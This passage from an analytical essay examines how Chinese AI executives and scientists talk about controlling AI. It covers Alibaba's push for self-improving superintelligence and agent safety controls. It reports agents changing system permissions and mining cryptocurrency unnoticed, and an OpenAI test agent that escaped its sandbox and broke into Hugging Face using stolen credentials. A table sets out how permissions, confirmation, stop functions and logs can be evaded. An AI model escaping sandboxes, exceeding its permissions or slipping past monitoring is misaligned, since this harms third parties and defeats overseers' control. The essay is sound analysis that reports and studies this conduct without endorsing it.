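| Text | Words on control | Who controls | What is controlled | Against what danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | "loss of control" | People, with designers and regulators able to see the truth | Systems that could copy themselves, seek power or deceive | Escape, and separately misuse |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "security controls", for model weights | The company, with advice from governments and others | Its most advanced models | Severe risks that the company defines |
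| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | "uncontrollable elements" | The company, by implication | Data, infrastructure and products, including agents and robots | Intrusion, leaks, faults and perhaps escape |
| Chinese framework, July 2025 | No *kekong* or *shikong* | The company | Data, access and infrastructure | Intrusion, leaks, faults and misuse |

For most of the 22 companies, signing the domestic pledge is little evidence of concern about AI escaping human control. *Anquan* in that text mainly means product testing and protection from attackers, and only two words in clause VI support a broader reading. Zhipu differs because its chief executive and chief scientist both signed statements that treat loss of control as a danger distinct from misuse. However, they signed as individuals, and the commitments Zhipu made as a company, in Seoul and in China, do not require it to test for that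 danger.

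## Executives on agents and superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

Executives can be blunter when they speak for themselves than in a pledge signed by more than 20 competitors, and two of them have taken almost opposite positions. Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), the chief executive of Alibaba, promises AI that will improve itself and surpass people, and published accounts of his speeches contain next to nothing about controlling it. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, calls loss of control inevitable. People who sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, usually use "controllable" in a more modest sense, to mean that the customer can limit what an agent does and check it afterwards.

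### Wu's road to superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that artificial general intelligence was now certain and was only a beginning. Li (2025) reported in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* that Alibaba's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI) that "can iterate on itself and surpass humans in every respect" (能自我迭代、全面超越人类). Wu described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them, then surpasses them. He thought the industry was in the second stage.

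*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a newsletter essay that includes an English text of the speech, gives more detail on the last stage. The AI would need raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries of it. A carmaker's chief executive now plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, but an ASI with all the data about cars could design a far better one. The AI would also build the systems for its own retraining and upgrade its own architecture. Each action would lead to a small adjustment, and millions of these would let the system evolve by itself.

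Wu says nothing about safety, risk or human control in either of these accounts from September 2025. The English text is short for a keynote and may be abridged, so he may have mentioned the subject briefly in the speech itself. The obstacles Li lists to the third stage are data, algorithms and energy.

The three questions are hard to apply to a speech that doesn't mention control. Wu came closest to naming a controller at the end, when he said ASI would multiply people's intellect as electricity had multiplied their physical strength. Electricity has no goals, so in this comparison people stay in charge without anyone having to arrange it. None of the five senses of "controllable" really fits the speech. Li calls Alibaba the only Chinese cloud company that can develop its whole range of technology itself, which resembles *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), but he presents this as a competitive strength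 rather than as protection from a foreign cut-off.

Wu made AI self-improvement the goal, whereas the Beijing statement of March 2024 ruled it out without explicit human approval and help. He does not discuss in either account who would approve it.

According to *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, this was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The essay traces the earlier caution to 2020, when Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's regulatory system and the share offering of Alibaba's affiliate Ant collapsed soon afterwards. Many founders then became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. The essay argues that Wu's speech owes a heavy debt to Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic optimism". I think Wu borrowed only the optimism, since several of the American executives who promise superintelligence also warn that it could be catastrophic.

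Wu described the road to ASI again on 7 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Zhang (2025) reported in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. Officials called for legal red lines at the same conference.

### "Zero participation"

A year later Alibaba presented self-improvement as something it was already doing. Wu opened the 2026 Hangzhou conference on 22 September by saying that "machines are becoming the main force in thinking" (机器正在成为思考的主力), in the wording of Zhejiang Daily's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026). He estimated that machines now do less than 3 percent as much thinking as people but will one day do more than 1,000 times as much. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports his forecast that they will then do 99.9 percent of all thinking.

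He named recursive self-improvement as the way to superintelligence. Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, describes this as a cycle in which the model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, builds training data and judges the results. Qwen3.8-Max, an Alibaba model, reportedly ran this cycle for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds with "zero participation" (零参与) by humans. On a chip design task, it reportedly ran for over 60 hours and used design software more than 10,000 times. These claims come from Alibaba's own event, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked them.

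"Zero participation" can't be literally true of the whole project, because people must have decided to start the cycle and supplied the computing power, and they could presumably have ended it. But during the month, the model was doing the research. Whether this crosses the red line in the Beijing statement, which didn't bind Alibaba, depends on how much the approval has to cover. If permission to start is enough, Alibaba's engineers gave it. If people must approve and help with each improvement, 33 rounds without them would cross the line.

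Concordia AI had warned about this kind of development two months earlier, in a monitoring report on 47 advanced models. The report named recursive self-improvement as one of four new safety challenges because it can lead to unexpected behaviour. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) summarises the warning.

Wu spoke of alignment once in the 2026 speech, according to Li's account. He wanted AI to understand sounds, images, expressions and movements as people do, and to "align with human culture, aesthetics and values" (对齐人类的文化、审美和价值观). In AI safety, alignment means making a system pursue the goals people intend. Wu's remark comes in a passage about perception and interaction, and seems closer to a call for a model that understands its users well.

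Control doesn't come up in two other reports of the speech, Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里巴巴发布号称性能最强AI晶片 加码数据中心建设* (2026) and a dispatch that IT之家 sent from the hall on 22 September. Reporters leave things out, so Wu may still have discussed it. But Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, noted the contrast with the United States, where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wu was planning a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters and more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. He wanted machines to do the heavy work and people to have time, creativity and the feeling for beauty, but he didn't include the final decision among the things left to people, as TC260's 2025 framework does.

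Zhejiang Daily's report uses *kekong* twice, both times in the phrase *zizhu kekong* ("autonomous and controllable"), which is the newspaper's wording rather than Wu's. The reporters explain recursive self-improvement as AI training itself, and welcome it for opening up new possibilities for superintelligence. In the next paragraph they praise "autonomous and controllable" computing infrastructure, applying "controllable" to the chips and not to the model that retrains itself.

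### The slogan at the Shanghai conference

The official meaning of the slogan had become clearer by then. Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a four-point speech. His second point was to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure *anquan kekong*" (確保安全可控). Here he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He also called for preventing misuse and keeping AI always "under human control" (處於人類控制之下), according to am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話* (2026).

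The list of measures closely resembles the one he gave the Politburo in April 2025, when he did not say who should be in control. This time the slogan and the human control clause came under the same heading. An executive who says *anquan kekong* after July 2026 can fairly claim that its official meaning includes human control, though it also includes preventing misuse.

VietTimes' *WAIC 2026* (2026) found the idea of "safe, trustworthy, controllable and traceable" AI at almost every stand. VietTimes took this as a sign that the industry agreed on the need for safety, but exhibitors could also have displayed Xi's theme just because it was good marketing.

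At the same fair, Baidu's staff asked the company's new agent to write an analysis of competing products. It broke the job into steps, searched for information and produced the document with "no need to intervene at any point" (全程無需幹預), in the words of HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會 超3000展品亮相 機械人進化「能幹活」* (2026). This is consistent with the slogan, since a user who doesn't need to intervene may still be able to. But the demonstration advertised that the agent didn't need to be controlled, and a buyer would also want to know what happens when a user does need to intervene.

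Tencent's language is even vaguer. Its research institute has a newer slogan, "put people at ease, make people greater" (让人放心，把人放大). *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report, credits the slogan with guiding the design and use of products and describes it as a continuation of "tech for good". The slogan doesn't specify who controls AI or what the danger is, and users might feel at ease with a system nobody can stop. In 2018, by contrast, Pony Ma asked whether AI could be controllable.

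DeepSeek and Zhipu didn't exhibit in Shanghai, and Moonshot's Kimi kept to a corner, according to TMTPost's *上海WAIC深度观察* (2026). Neither their low profile nor their competitors' speeches show what their leaders think about control. For Zhipu and MiniMax, the share prospectuses are a better source, because companies have to warn investors about serious risks in a prospectus but not at an exhibition stand.

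### What "controllable" means in an agent

The risks of AI agents include unwanted actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, as well as the bad answers a chatbot can give. Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) describes attention shifting from what a model "outputs" to what AI "will do". Wei Kai (魏凯), who heads CAICT's AI institute, told the newspaper that agents would depend on identity checks, permission controls, behaviour audits, anomaly monitoring and real-time response.

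Customers of Yunji Technology (云迹科技), which supplies robots to hotels, used to worry about data leaks, but Xie Yunpeng (谢云鹏), its chief development officer, said they now ask "why did the AI make this decision?" (AI为什么作出这一决策) and whether anyone can trace a fault afterwards. The newspaper summarises the aim as reliable decisions and "controllable actions" (行动可控). Here the hotel and its supplier control the robot's actions, and the danger is a malfunction around guests. The concern is not foreign suppliers, political content or a robot that deliberately acts against the hotel.

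Yang Xiaofang (楊小芳), a senior expert on agent security at Alibaba, made a similar argument in Shanghai. She said companies now have to manage agents that keep changing, so they should analyse the agents' behaviour and move "from passive control to active engineering management" (從被動控制走向主動的工程化管理). In this view, the company controls the agent throughout a project, and the danger is that the agent will start doing something it did not do in testing. Her remark is also consistent with "control" meaning the firm's control of its product, although it leaves more room for an agent that acts against instructions. Yang is a specialist well below Wu in the company, but her statement on control is more useful than anything reported from his speeches.

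In March 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw became a craze in China under the nickname "lobster", Zhou Hongyi warned that such an agent sometimes hallucinates and "may delete all the files on your C drive" (China Review News Agency, *“龍蝦”爆紅 小心AI或出現幻覺全刪C盤*, 2026). He was also developing a similar agent that would be easier to use.

| Control | What it does | Effect on an agent that starts deleting the drive | Where it stops short |
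|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Limit the files, accounts and tools the agent can use | Block the deletion, if the drive is off limits | The agent may find a flaw in the software that enforces the limit |
| Human confirmation | Makes the agent ask before a risky step | Lets the user refuse | The user may approve without reading, or the agent may avoid asking |
| Stop function | Halts the agent on command | Saves whatever is left | It may not reach a copy running elsewhere |
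| Logs | Record what the agent did | Show what went wrong, too late for the files | They may miss steps that the agent takes outside the monitored system |

All four measures work well against an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to evade controls. Human confirmation becomes impractical first. At the pace Alibaba reported for its chip design task, a supervisor who had to approve every use of the software would have had to answer nearly three requests a minute for 60 hours. In practice the operator has to list the risky steps in advance, and the list may not include an unexpected one.

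The way companies charge for agents may add to the pressure. Li Feifei (李飞飞), the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, expects customers to "pay for the final result" (为最终结果付费) instead of for computing time, according to Zhao Ying's *阿里云WAIC论坛*. A seller paid only for finished tasks has a reason to give its agents broad permissions and interrupt them rarely. Alibaba Cloud also sells safeguards against the risks this creates, and it showed sandboxes (sealed environments for running agents) and security tools at the same forum.

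Operator control overlaps with human control of an escaping AI because both begin with the same tools. An agent with few permissions has fewer ways to escape, and the "one-click control" in TC260's framework is a stop function for emergencies. But the operator's tools work only if the agent stays inside the system they cover. HK01 reports that agents had already put this condition in doubt in 2026 by changing system permissions at night and using company servers to mine cryptocurrency without telling the engineers. Someone reading the logs might notice either action.

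### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger failure became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and deliberately lowered some safeguards. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI失控︱OpenAI旗下AI代理自行入侵初创公司 专家：网络安全响警钟* (2026), an agent reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold material related to the test. The agent escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems, using stolen credentials in the process.

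The newspaper put *shikong* (失控, "out of control") in its headline and wrote that the agent had "broken away from human control" (脱离人类控制), the expression TC260 uses for an AI that escapes. OpenAI had failed to control its own system, while Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion like any other, except that no human was directing it. The incident therefore fits two of the five senses of *anquan*, depending on which company is considered.

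The permissions failed because the agent found a way around the sandbox. Monitoring worked better, as OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity and Hugging Face detected and blocked the intrusion. The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control of the agent after losing it for a time. It still went well beyond an ordinary fault, since the agent pursued its assigned task by means nobody had authorised.

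A Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, played a small part in the defence. Hugging Face said leading American models refused to process the attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the data and stolen credentials in-house. Anyone can download the model, so Hugging Face, not Zhipu, had full control of it. That helped the defence, but an attacker could also have run the model outside Zhipu's control.

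TechWeb's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026) dates Zhou's first comments to 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day he was calling the incident a watershed for AI *anquan*. JRJ's *周鸿祎：OpenAI智能体事件是AI安全关键分水岭* (2026) has the fullest version of his argument. He rejected the idea that the AI had awakened and rebelled, and called the incident "goal-driven loss of control" (目标驱动型失控), in which a system has no malicious intent but behaves in ways people cannot predict. JRJ labels its article as AI-generated, so that phrase may not be his exact wording, but Sina's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026) also reports the watershed remark.

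Zhou says developers should control agents that can act in the world. The danger he describes is that an agent will pursue its goal by harmful means. This is human control in the full sense, and it does not concern prohibited content or foreign suppliers. His account is also more precise than most Chinese policy texts because he explains how an AI could get out of control without becoming conscious. His claim that agent safety is "ten times" as serious a problem as model safety is just emphasis.

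He went further in an interview published on October 14 in TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), saying, "AI going out of control is a certainty, it is unavoidable" (AI失控是一个确定性的事，不可避免). He also mocked the industry, joking that a company is now embarrassed to claim it has general intelligence if it can't report its own model going out of control. He described the current mood as stepping on the accelerator while shouting for the brakes (一边踩油门，一边喊刹车).

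The interview's headline is that AI ends in *anquan* (安全), not in energy. 360 sells cybersecurity, so the word could refer to a problem for humanity or to the company's market. Zhou clearly has a commercial interest in alarming people about agents. That is a reason to doubt the claim of "certainty", which no published method could support with evidence, but his account of the Hugging Face incident holds up without that claim.

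### Zhang Hongjiang and the scientists

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), who had no security product to sell, reached almost the same diagnosis. He spoke at the FutureChina Global Forum on 24 September 2026 as a distinguished visiting professor at Tsinghua University, not as a company head. He found it "quite shocking" that OpenAI's models had shown abilities beyond the limits people had set. He said that even an agent that was never given permission for something "may still break through limits and go out of control" (仍可能会突破限制失控) and cause unforeseen damage. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026) also reports his view that AI can do this without malice, just to finish a task.

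In this statement, people must control the agent by setting limits, and the danger is that it will exceed those limits, so Zhang's *shikong* means loss of human control. His concern goes beyond the agent seller's "controllable", because he assumes that someone has set the permissions properly and that the agent gets past them. At the same forum, HSBC's chief information officer in Singapore used *kekong* in the ordinary way, saying the bank puts an AI system into service only after a trial has confirmed that the risks are "controllable" (风险可控).

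Zhang did not think individual companies or countries would restrain themselves in a race, and wanted international coordination that put safety above competition. He admitted that nobody yet knows how serious an accident would have to be before one country should tell another about it.

Sheehan observed in 2024 that scientists lead this debate in China. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Sheehan thought business leaders were less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Chinese AI companies had also published relatively little safety research.

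Chinese scientists have spoken explicitly about AI risks for years, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three of them. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Zhang Bo (张钹) of Tsinghua warned at Wuzhen in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines while their intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to control, not that machines had escaped.

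Zhang Bo also thinks that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so it cannot be completely under human control. If he is right, "controllable" superintelligence may be partly a contradiction, and a company that promises it should explain how much control it would give up. Wu does not address this problem in the speeches as reported.

Most of these remarks were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. Official outlets also discuss the safety of superintelligence, so an executive who raised it would not have been breaking a taboo. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview published in February 2026, a commentator from the *People's Daily* asked Zeng Yi (曾毅), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, why safety should be the top priority for superintelligence.

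Not all of the scientists are impartial, though, and they don't always practise what they recommend. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although Zhou Bowen's laboratory has produced a great deal.

Sheehan's observation still holds for 2025 and 2026, with the large exception of Zhou Hongyi. Commercial interest explains some of the difference between executives. Zhou sells protection from AI that misbehaves and talks about that danger constantly. Wu sells models and computing power and, in the reports of his speeches, hardly mentions it. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek and Eric Xu of Huawei treat it as mostly a problem for the future or for the Americans. Zhang Peng of Zhipu doesn't fit this pattern, because he sells models but signed the Beijing red lines.
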